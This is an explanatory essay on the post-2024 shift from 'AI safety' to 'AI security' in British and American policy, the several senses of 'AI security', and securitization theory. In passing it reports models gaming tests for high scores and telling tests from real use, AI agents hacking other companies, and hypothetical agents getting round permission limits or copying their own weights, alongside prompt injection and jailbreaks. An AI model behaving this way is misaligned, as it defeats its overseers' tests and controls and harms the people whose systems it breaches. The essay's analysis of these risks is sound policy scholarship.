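# The security framing of AI risk after 2024, and securitization theory as a way to judge it

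## AI risk and the word "safety" before 2025

AI safety covers research and policy that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including accidents and systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Governments took it up in earnest in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute. From early 2025, the two governments and some of the companies that build the most powerful AI talked about security instead. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that June.

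In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Whether AI has gone through that process depends a good deal on how people understood its risks beforehand. In the autumn of 2023, before the new security vocabulary arrived, officials had already put biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking on the safety agenda, next to bias, privacy and machines that escape human control.

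### The vocabulary of AI risk

Policy on advanced AI mostly concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write an essay, debug a program and answer a chemistry question, while a narrow one only plays chess or ranks search results. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model in 2025. Because the standard is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model simply because its competitors improve. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had a slightly wider scope, which included some specialised systems if their capacity for harm was comparable to that of the most capable general-purpose models.

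A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are the strengths of the connections between nodes in a network, and training adjusts them repeatedly as the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The same source, the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs very little, and whoever has the copy has the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does with its V3.2 model. A developer who does this cannot recall the model later, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

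Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Earlier analysts had mostly considered only misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for a malicious purpose, such as faking a real person's voice to run a phishing scam. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something.

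Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, belongs on the accident side of that division. Unlike the car that misreads the road, a misaligned system may perform very competently, but at the wrong task. For example, a model may exploit a loophole in a test to get a high score without doing the work the testers wanted to measure. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common over the previous year, as had models distinguishing tests from real use. They concluded that testing could miss a dangerous capability.

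The extreme case is loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Milder forms have since become less hypothetical. By October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) had hacked into other companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

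Structural risk is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives, institutions or power, with no single culprit or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their main example from nuclear deterrence, which works only while each side trusts that enough of its weapons would survive a first attack to strike back. If AI gets much better at sifting sensor data, a rival could track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. In a crisis, a government that fears losing those weapons has a reason to escalate first, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would then have raised the odds of war, even if no AI system took part in it.

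They tell the perspectives apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved better. A better-behaved user could have prevented much of the harm from misuse, and a more careful engineer much of the harm from an accident. A structural risk would remain about as great, because the next person would face the same pressures.

Real cases do not always fall on one side of that line. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person in an accident whose causes were largely commercial. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking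 of cutting the unit.

Newer documents use slightly different labels. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Their systemic risks overlap heavily with structural ones. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

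### What governments meant by safety in 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit opened. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", and it covers biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers". Most of the others have little to do with national security and cover areas such as workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and civil liberties.

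The order's key category was the "dual-use foundation model", roughly a very large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The drafters' examples were a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that automates the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and one that evades human control by deception. A single legal definition thus covered both misuse and misalignment, and the drafters treated both as risks to security.

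Companies developing such models had to tell the federal government about their training runs, the results of their safety tests, and the physical and digital protections around their model weights. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed rule, this applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days.

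Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. For this he used an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity and the emergency economic powers that go with it. Defence law and emergency law were therefore part of American AI policy more than a year before either institute changed its name.

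The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration with the European Union. The signatories attributed the substantial risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought that the harm could be catastrophic, whether deliberate or unintentional.

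The signatories also called bias, fairness, privacy and human rights critically important, but they did so in an earlier paragraph on AI in daily life. The phrase "particular safety risks" introduces the later paragraph on frontier AI. One can read this as an early ranking, although the signatories set no explicit order of priority. They proposed to cooperate through shared research, more summits, and "risk-based policies" that each country would fit to its own laws. They did not name any hostile state, which would have been awkward with China taking part.

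Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on 2 November and gave a permanent home to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team formed in April. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She was applying the image to a surprise for all of humanity, though the original Sputnik had alarmed one side in the Cold War.

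On the scope of the new body the paper is blunt: "Both AI safety and security are in scope." The institute's early tests were to cover four areas:

- capabilities that help malicious people, such as cybercrime, biological and chemical science, disinformation and weapons acquisition;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's own safeguards, including the problem of insecure model weights;
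- loss of control, including the ability to deceive human operators or to copy itself without help.

National security was part of the argument for having a public institute. Companies can test their own models for many things, but the government argued that only a state could run tests related to national security, because they require very sensitive knowledge. The institute had no regulatory powers and would not certify any system as safe. Decisions about release stayed with the companies.

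The American institute followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the British summit, in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took part. NIST (2023), the federal standards agency that housed the institute, described it as part of the agency's response to Biden's order. According to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first tasks were to help develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce had a staffed institute and a consortium of about 280 members.

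The 2023 lists already included weapons and hacking, so the 2025 change of vocabulary does not show that governments had just discovered them. It is harder to tell what happened to the other risks on those lists, and the name alone is a poor guide. Bengio and colleagues kept "Safety" in the title of the *International AI Safety Report*, and they still define the safety of an AI system to cover both malicious misuse and malfunction. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, however, they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and left broader concerns to other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel. A change of name and a narrowing of the agenda can each happen without the other, so they need to be checked separately.

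The 2023 US framework ended when Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a US Code note reproduced by CounselStack. A further order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order. The revocation also ended the duty to report on large training runs and on the protection of model weights, which would ordinarily count as a security measure.

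### Chronology, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: The Bletchley summit meets; Britain opens its AI Safety Institute and the United States announces one.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
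- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish the second *International AI Safety Report*, with a narrower scope.
- Late September 2026: Trump tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence; its 120-day term runs past December.
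- By November 2026: Reports refer to CAISI by a new acronym, CAISSI.

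## The different meanings of "AI security"

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, journalists disagreed about what "security" meant. Some saw a turn to protecting computers from hackers, as in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and other threats that use AI.

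Either reading is reasonable, because people use "AI security" in at least five senses. These involve different opponents, experts and government powers, so evidence about one may have little bearing on another.

### Five senses of the term

- System security: protecting AI systems from attack. An attacker can alter an input so that a model misreads it (an adversarial input), plant bad examples in the data a model learns from (data poisoning), or hide instructions in text that a model will process (prompt injection).
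- Weight security: protecting AI developers from theft, above all the theft of their model weights, but also of their code and training methods.
- Defence use: using AI as a tool of armed forces, police, intelligence agencies or the people who defend computer networks.
- Public protection: protecting people and the state from threats that AI makes possible or makes worse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.
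- National lead: keeping one country's AI ahead of its rivals' AI.

AI can be secure in one sense but not in another. A country can lead the world in AI even if its models are easy to hijack, and a model that nobody could steal may still help someone commit fraud.

System security is the oldest of these meanings among researchers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a field-wide agenda published in July, describes early work as mostly dealing with inputs that fool classifiers and with defences against poisoned data. The field widened once language models began to write code and act with some independence. The agenda now defines AI security as the challenges, capabilities and practices that arise where cybersecurity and AI meet. Its list includes protecting model weights, testing whether models make cyberattacks easier, using AI to strengthen cyber defences,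 and containing AI agents that may be malicious.

That definition covers system security, weight security, and the parts of defence use and public protection that involve computers. It doesn't cover a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. Gekker and colleagues add that the term can also refer to AI's role in national security strategy, which they call "not our primary scope".

The British definitions changed more abruptly. In the institute's founding paper of 2023, the UK government defined AI security as protecting AI models and systems from malicious attacks that might disrupt, damage, steal or leak them. AI safety was the wider term and covered many types of harm, "deliberate or accidental", so using a chatbot for fraud was a safety problem. Fifteen months later, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government tied the institute's new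 name to "the risks AI poses to national security and crime" and gave it a team on criminal misuse. Using a chatbot for fraud now counted as a security problem.

Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, has stayed closer to the British wording of 2023. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and damage to their integrity. It also says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both "safety" and "security" inconsistently.

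### Where researchers draw the line between safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines security as the system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it works when its users need it).

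They use a textbook example to show why intent matters to an engineer. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

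Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security by what needs protecting. For them, safety is about the harm a system does to the world around it, and security is about the harm malicious outsiders do to the system. They agree that safety work has mostly dealt with accidents and security work with attackers, but they treat this as a habit of the two fields that has been weakening.

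A safety engineer usually tries to keep a model's average harm low over the inputs it is likely to meet, while a security engineer tries to keep the worst harm low over every input an attacker could pick. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that would be triggered by accident once in a million queries. At ten million queries a day, that is about ten failures, but an attacker who has found how to trigger the fault can do so every time.

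So a safeguard can be good by one standard and poor by the other. For example, training models to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm but works much less well against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around the refusals. The goals can also conflict, because training a model to withstand adversarial inputs may make it less accurate on ordinary ones.

Qi and colleagues conclude that anyone managing AI risk needs both safety and security and should say so explicitly, because people who conflate the two tend to neglect one. They counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in one 2023 technical report on a language model. A word count is crude evidence, and their example from medicine is stronger. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices, but it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider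 cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the matter in 2022.

The intent test works well for choosing a defence. An engineer who expects only accidents will pick a checksum, which is the wrong choice if there is an attacker on the line. The test works less well for dividing up policy. Thieves, hackers and fraudsters all act on purpose, so weight security, system security and most of public protection fall into the same category. A country's lead in AI doesn't fit the test at all, since a rival that trains a better model hasn't attacked anyone.

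Misuse is hard to classify on either account. Lin and colleagues put it at the intersection of safety and security. Qi and colleagues reason that malicious use defeats safety's aim of preventing harm, but that stopping a determined user takes security methods.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI agent is arranging a work trip and opens a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send him the employee's files. NIST calls this agent hijacking, and lists stealing a user's data and running malicious code among the possible results. System security applies here. Public protection also applies if the attacker uses the agent against third parties, for example to break into a hospital's network. Weight security and the national lead do not apply.

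The intent test gives the right answer here, because an attacker deliberately exploits a weakness. But nobody intended the weakness, which is that the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads. Lin and colleagues would count some flaws of this type as safety problems that become security risks.

In the next case, a man falsely claims to be a vaccine researcher, and a chatbot helps him grow a dangerous pathogen. Public protection applies, and system security arguably does too. He has not broken into anything, but Qi and colleagues would treat the safeguard as worth protecting in its own right, so getting past it is a security failure even if the advice is useless. CAISI staff took a similarly broad view in 2026 when they assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights. Under "safeguards and security", they reported both how well it resisted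 hijacking and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models.

This case is harder for the intent test, because a real vaccine researcher could type the same words and get the same answer. Under the test, the two conversations fall into different categories because of a motive the developer cannot see. Some users also fall in between, such as those who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

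The distinction may still matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States a company with no safeguards could be liable for resulting harm, but if users bypassed safeguards that met best practice, a court might find that the company had not caused the harm.

If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights and runs the model at home, that is primarily a failure of weight security. System security is involved only in that the developer has lost confidentiality, since the original model still works as before. The national lead is at stake if the service belongs to a rival, which now has the model without having paid to build it. Public protection applies if the thieves use the model to write malware, but not if they only translate documents with it. If their army uses the model, that is defence use from their side.

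Irma Arguello, in a paper that borrows from nuclear non-proliferation, compares model weights to fissile material, the part of a nuclear weapon that governments guard most closely. The comparison captures why people want to guard weights, but it is less apt for copying, because a thief can copy weights without reducing what the owner has, unlike a thief who takes uranium. Once a developer has published its weights, securing them no longer protects anything, but the public needs at least as much protection as before.

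Finally, suppose an agent on a software task runs into a limit on its permissions and finds a way round it, though nobody attacked it or told it to do this. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure, since they class misaligned objectives with bugs and design errors. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI staff instead listed the behaviour of uncompromised models that "pursue misaligned objectives" as a security risk, alongside attacks on agents. Their criterion was whether something threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not anybody meant harm.

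On that view, the rule-breaking agent is a system security problem. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, was concerned with protecting the public in his DSIT letter to Parliament about the renamed institute. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. If the agent copied its own weights to an outside server, it would also be a weight security problem.

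The intent test doesn't work here because there is no attacker, yet many of the defences are the ones a company would use against a hacker, such as giving the agent only the permissions its task needs and monitoring how it uses them. Gekker and colleagues go further and recommend modelling AI systems as possible attackers of the computers they run on.

### How an argument moves from one sense to another

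An argument equivocates when a word changes its meaning between the evidence and the conclusion. With five senses available, this is easy to do, and the speaker may not notice. A typical case goes like this:

1. Testers show that a foreign model is easy to hijack. This is evidence about system security.
2. An official calls the model a security risk, which is true in the same sense.
3. The audience takes this to mean a risk to national security, which is a claim about public protection.
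4. The official concludes that the country should stop relying on foreign AI, or spend more on its own. That is a measure for the national lead.

The argument needs at least two more premises: that hijacked foreign models would do harm on a national scale, and that the proposed measure would reduce that harm. Both could be true, but the hijacking tests are not evidence for either.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 led to something close to this. According to GovConExec, the evaluators compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost every measure. The DeepSeek models were also far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists security with performance,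 cost and adoption as areas where DeepSeek lagged, then says that security shortcomings and censorship may pose risks to developers, consumers and "U.S. national security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The evaluators had tested models from only one Chinese developer, but Lutnick's conclusion covered all foreign AI, including that of American allies. Performance and cost do not determine whether a model is dangerous to rely on, unless "security" means the country's lead in AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), the evaluators also called Chinese models "adversary AI", so their description already referred to the models' country of origin.

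In fairness, the evaluators only wrote that the shortcomings "may" pose risks. A model that outsiders can easily hijack would be a bad choice for sensitive government software. The evaluators also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, which is a separate reason for concern.

One way to tell which meaning matters to a speaker is to ask whether better test results would change their view. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. An official worried about hijacking should therefore be at least a little less worried about GLM-5.2 than about the others. An official who opposes them all equally must have another reason, possibly a good one, and should argue for it directly.

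NIST's request for information on AI agents has a milder shift between meanings of security. Its drafters wrote that security problems could slow the adoption of agents and so hold back American economic competitiveness. In the next sentence they warned that security vulnerabilities might lead to catastrophic harm through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Together the two sentences cover system security, the national lead and public protection. The drafters then excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which made the inquiry much narrower than the dangers they had used to justify it. No new powers depended on the passage, because the officials were only asking for comments.

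Gekker and colleagues present a more complicated case. They largely set national security strategy aside, yet a national AI deterrence strategy comes first in their summary table of the ten priorities their experts considered most important. Under this strategy, the United States would threaten consequences, such as sanctions, against states that steal or sabotage American AI. This is partly a way to protect model weights through diplomacy, so it fits their definition better than it first seems to. But they also support it by citing the White House's aim of keeping American leadership in AI. In discussing partnerships between government and AI companies, they name maintaining the American lead as a shared objective alongside preventing theft.

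Gekker and colleagues open with a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, while 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. The survey gives companies a reason to test their software, but it does not show whether sanctions would deter a foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues have separate evidence for their deterrence proposal, including their own interviews and a US intelligence assessment that names AI as a target for foreign spies. They therefore do not commit the fallacy, but somebody who cited the survey to support a deterrence budget would.

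The definition of AI security also deserves scrutiny because some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell the testing and monitoring they recommend, and a wide definition expands the market for those services. The contributors disclosed this, and the think tank RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. The experts also ranked a shared vocabulary ninth among the most cost-effective priorities. The paper sensibly warns against fixing definitions too early, since some disagreements about words are really disagreements about substance.

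### Languages with one word for both

English has separate words for safety and security, but some languages usually use one word for both. Qi and colleagues point out that Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. German *Sicherheit* is similar. French *sécurité* usually covers both as well, although French also has *sûreté*, which specialists use to mean safety in the nuclear industry and security in aviation. Speakers of these languages can still make the distinction with a longer phrase.

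When a language has one word for both "safety" and "security", a legal text can obscure the difference between them. In English, the European Union's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The German text uses *Sicherheit* for both terms and the French uses *sécurité*, so only the word "national" separates a goal of the law from an exemption to it. Every language version has equal legal force. A translator working into English must choose between the two words, and may add a precision that the original lacks.

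The ambiguity also affects names. A translator who used *anquan* for both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" would make the British renaming invisible to Chinese readers. France's national institute has *sécurité* in its title, which an English writer has to translate as either "safety" or "security".

Diplomats faced this problem earlier with nuclear weapons. In American usage, nuclear safety meant preventing accidents and nuclear security meant stopping malicious people. Qi and colleagues, drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding, report that the United States often found safety techniques easier to share with other countries, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. The United States therefore had to specify which it was offering, especially in translation.

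They expect similar confusion over AI. If the United States proposed an agreement on "AI safety", intending it to cover defence against attackers, a partner used to the nuclear distinction might be surprised by the scope. In Chinese or Russian talks, each side could instead agree to a word that the other understands more broadly. Negotiators can avoid much of this by naming the task, such as preventing the theft of weights, and using the general term only in the title.

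### One institution for several senses

The different senses of "AI security" overlap, so they don't each need their own agency. If a hacker takes control of a self-driving car and crashes it, a security breach has caused a safety failure, and an investigator would need to look at both. A safeguard against dangerous answers also does little good if any determined user can get round it. The UK government accepted this overlap in 2023, when it made one institute responsible for both safety and security.

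The institute still works this way under its new name. In May and June 2026 the AI Security Institute published work on how fast AI hacking skills are growing, whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and how models respond when users ask whether they are talking to an AI. According to its page on the government's website, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that would also have suited its old name. The same people can often do several of these jobs, because testing whether a user can trick a model into giving weapons advice takes much the same skills as testing whether an attacker can hijack it.

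System security, weight security and public protection share experts and seldom conflict, but the pursuit of a national lead can conflict with all three. If testers find a flaw that affects every country's models, they protect the most people by telling every developer, including foreign ones. An agency whose job is to keep its country ahead has a reason to tell only its own developers. CAISI is in this position because it measures how vulnerable models are and also compares American models with Chinese ones under a government plan to secure American leadership. A finding that American models are more secure serves both purposes. The finding could still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want the test data.

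## Securitization theory: how an issue becomes a matter of security

The word "security" can win officials powers that "safety" or "welfare" would not, whichever sense of "security" they have in mind. Securitization theory is an account of how that happens. Ole Wæver proposed it in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) because he disagreed with how his colleagues were rethinking security at the end of the Cold War.

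Many scholars wanted to extend the concept of security beyond armies to welfare, migration and the environment. Wæver thought they were wrong to keep assuming that security exists independently of what anyone says about it and that more of it is always better. He also saw no natural limit to the extension. If everything that can hurt a person is a security problem, "security" ends up meaning whatever is politically desirable.

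### Security as something people do with words

Wæver took his alternative from the philosophy of language, in which a speech act is an utterance that does something instead of describing something. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so, and people can place a bet or name a ship in the same way. On Wæver's account, a state representative who calls a development a security problem also performs a speech act, by claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

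This claim differs from ordinary political appeals because it demands priority over other issues. Wæver's test is whether the danger could undermine a country's political order and so change the terms on which it decides everything else. A country that loses its sovereignty no longer controls its schools or taxes, so a threat to sovereignty has to be dealt with first. Leaders also need the means to back up their words, such as an army that can resist an invasion.

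Wæver developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998), the standard statement of what scholars now call the Copenhagen School. They kept the traditional link between security and survival, but looked for it in five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Their vocabulary works the same way in each:

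- The securitizing actor is the person or body that presents an issue as a threat, usually a political leader or an official.
- The referent object is the thing that supposedly needs protection. It is most often a state, but it can be a nation's identity or, in macrosecuritization, the whole of humanity.
- An existential threat is a danger to the survival of that object. A state dies when it loses its sovereignty, while a society may fear that it will no longer be able to live as itself.
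- Exceptional measures are actions that break or bypass normal political rules, such as secrecy or detention without trial.
- The audience consists of the people whose acceptance the actor needs.

Speech acts can fail. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a hull, for example, has not named the ship. Stritzel (2007) discusses three conditions that Buzan and Wæver thought would help a security claim succeed, though none guarantees success. The speaker should describe an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. It also helps if the speaker holds a position of authority, and if the alleged threat has features that people already associate with danger. A column of tanks at the border is therefore easier to securitize than a trade deficit.

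### Securitizing moves and completed securitizations

An official who calls an issue an existential threat is making a securitizing move. In Léonard and Kaunert's summary of the original theory, the issue becomes a security issue only when the audience accepts that move. Until then, it remains either outside politics or within ordinary politics, where ministers debate it, spend money on it and can be outvoted.

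Scholars disagree about how much has to happen after an audience accepts the argument. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* quotes a demanding passage from the 1998 book, where a securitization consists of an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between political units through "breaking free of rules". Elsewhere in the book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that the argument win enough support to make emergency measures possible, even if nobody takes any.

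For Floyd, a securitization instead succeeds when the actor, or someone under the actor's instructions, behaves differently and the actor cites the threat to justify the change. The new behaviour can be ordinary, so a police unit with a normal budget would count under her test but not under the demanding one. The choice of test matters for AI, where many responses to date have been measures such as a new name, team or budget line. The demanding test has the advantage of distinguishing securitization from a government simply taking a problem seriously.

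### An example: the missile and the power station

Suppose that country A fires a missile into country B and kills five people. That evening, B's president says on television that A has attacked the nation, that more missiles may follow within days, and that the air force must destroy the launch site. Parliament approves the strike the next morning after an hour's debate, and newspapers agree not to report where the planes are based.

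The securitizing actor is the president, and her audience is parliament. The referent object is the state of B, not the five people who died, since nothing can protect them now. She has named an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. The measures are exceptional because bombing a neighbour and keeping secrets from the public both break normal rules. The securitization is complete because parliament has accepted these measures.

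Suppose A has also built a coal power station near the border, and its smoke kills about ten people in B every year. If B bombed it, most people would think its government had gone mad. They would expect B to commission a health study, complain to A's ambassador and perhaps go to court. Canada and the United States had a similar dispute over fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farmland in Washington State. They took it to arbitration, which ended in 1941 with damages and limits on the fumes.

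The power station kills twice as many people in its first year as the missile did, and it goes on killing, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference. Intent explains part of it. Wæver points out that security has traditionally been about one will trying to override another, and that environmental damage is generally unintentional. Firing the missile was plainly an act of will, while the smoke is a by-product, even if A's government knows where the wind will carry it.

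The president could still try to securitize the power station by claiming that A built it there to empty B's border provinces, that the provinces will be uninhabitable within five years, and that only force will stop it. This claim is a securitizing move. It succeeds if members of parliament let her mobilise the army and suspend elections in the border provinces. If they vote for a fund to buy air filters instead, the move fails and the issue stays in ordinary politics, even though the smoke is the same.

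If A later lets inspectors in and cleans up the chimneys, B may send its soldiers home, restore the elections and leave the rest to a joint commission of engineers. That would be a desecuritization, the move of an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics.

### Whether the threat is real

The analysis of the example deliberately does not depend on whether the president was right. Wæver and his colleagues study what happens when a leader gives a danger the status of a security issue. They do not deny that missiles kill people, but a real danger may never get that status, as with the smoke, and a false one may get it quickly.

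Wæver also had a practical reason for this. If many people in a country say that immigration threatens their national identity, a scholar who treats security as an objective condition has to either tell them they are mistaken, which rarely persuades anyone, or agree with them and so help to securitize immigration. Wæver wanted a third option, in which the scholar takes the fear seriously, studies the effects of treating it as a security matter, and asks whether the government could deal with it another way.

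Securitization theory cannot settle whether a threat is real, which is the question most people care about. Finding out whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, for example, takes biologists and experiments. Under the theory, an official can securitize an issue without exaggerating it, although some writers use "securitized" as a polite word for "hyped". A separate literature, in which Floyd is prominent, covers when securitization is morally justified, and there it matters whether the threat is real.

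### Why Wæver preferred less security

Wæver sets aside whether a threat is real, but he is wary of labelling it a security issue. Security measures cut short the open debate and bargaining of normal politics, and this usually benefits those already in power the most. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde regard security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics. They accept that it is sometimes unavoidable, for instance against a determined aggressor, but think desecuritization is usually the better long-term aim.

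Wæver's own case was Cold War Europe. He describes how communist governments in Central and Eastern Europe saw almost any contact between their societies and the West as a potential danger, so that a challenge to the ruling party could become a challenge to the survival of the state. Reformers had to avoid giving these governments an excuse to invoke security, an aim Wæver summed up as "less security, more politics!"

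West German leaders acted on a similar idea. Chancellor Willy Brandt spoke of stabilising the status quo to overcome it. The West removed some of the threats that the eastern regimes could point to, which made it harder for them to justify repression. Wæver claims only that this policy probably softened the regimes, not that it brought them down in 1989. He argues that when the final crisis came, the elites had lost faith in their own story and nobody at the centre was willing to give the call to order, so the speech act failed. He admits that this surprised analysts like him, so the theory was better at explaining the collapse afterwards than at predicting it.

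He also uses the environment to show what the label can cost when the problem is real and serious:

- People expect the state to defend them, and central state action suits many environmental problems badly, especially global ones.
- They begin to think in terms of "us" and "them", and look abroad for the culprit instead of at their own pollution.
- Because security means defending what exists, it can protect arrangements that do not deserve it.

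For these reasons, Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers pay for environmental damage, which he thought would do more in the long run than giving governments emergency powers. Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* describes this preference as part of the theory's original design, which held that it is usually better to treat religion as religion and the environment as the environment than to treat either as a matter of security.

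The power station shows the weakness in this preference. Ordinary politics might let ten people die every year for decades because the victims are few, poor or far from the capital. Buzan acknowledged that calling something a security problem is a powerful way to mobilise people, which is why campaigners are tempted to do it. The case for desecuritization therefore depends on how well normal politics works in a given place. It was strong against the governments of Eastern Europe, where the alternative to security was more freedom, but it is weaker where the alternative is neglect.

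### Who is the audience?

If acceptance completes a securitization, it matters whose acceptance counts, and the 1998 book is vague about this. Thierry Balzacq's *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) argued that the book relied too heavily on the speech act and neglected the listeners. He wrote that in practice a speaker has to persuade particular people in particular circumstances, and that their mood and power affect the outcome. He distinguished the moral support of the wider public from the formal support of a body that can authorise the measure, such as a parliament.

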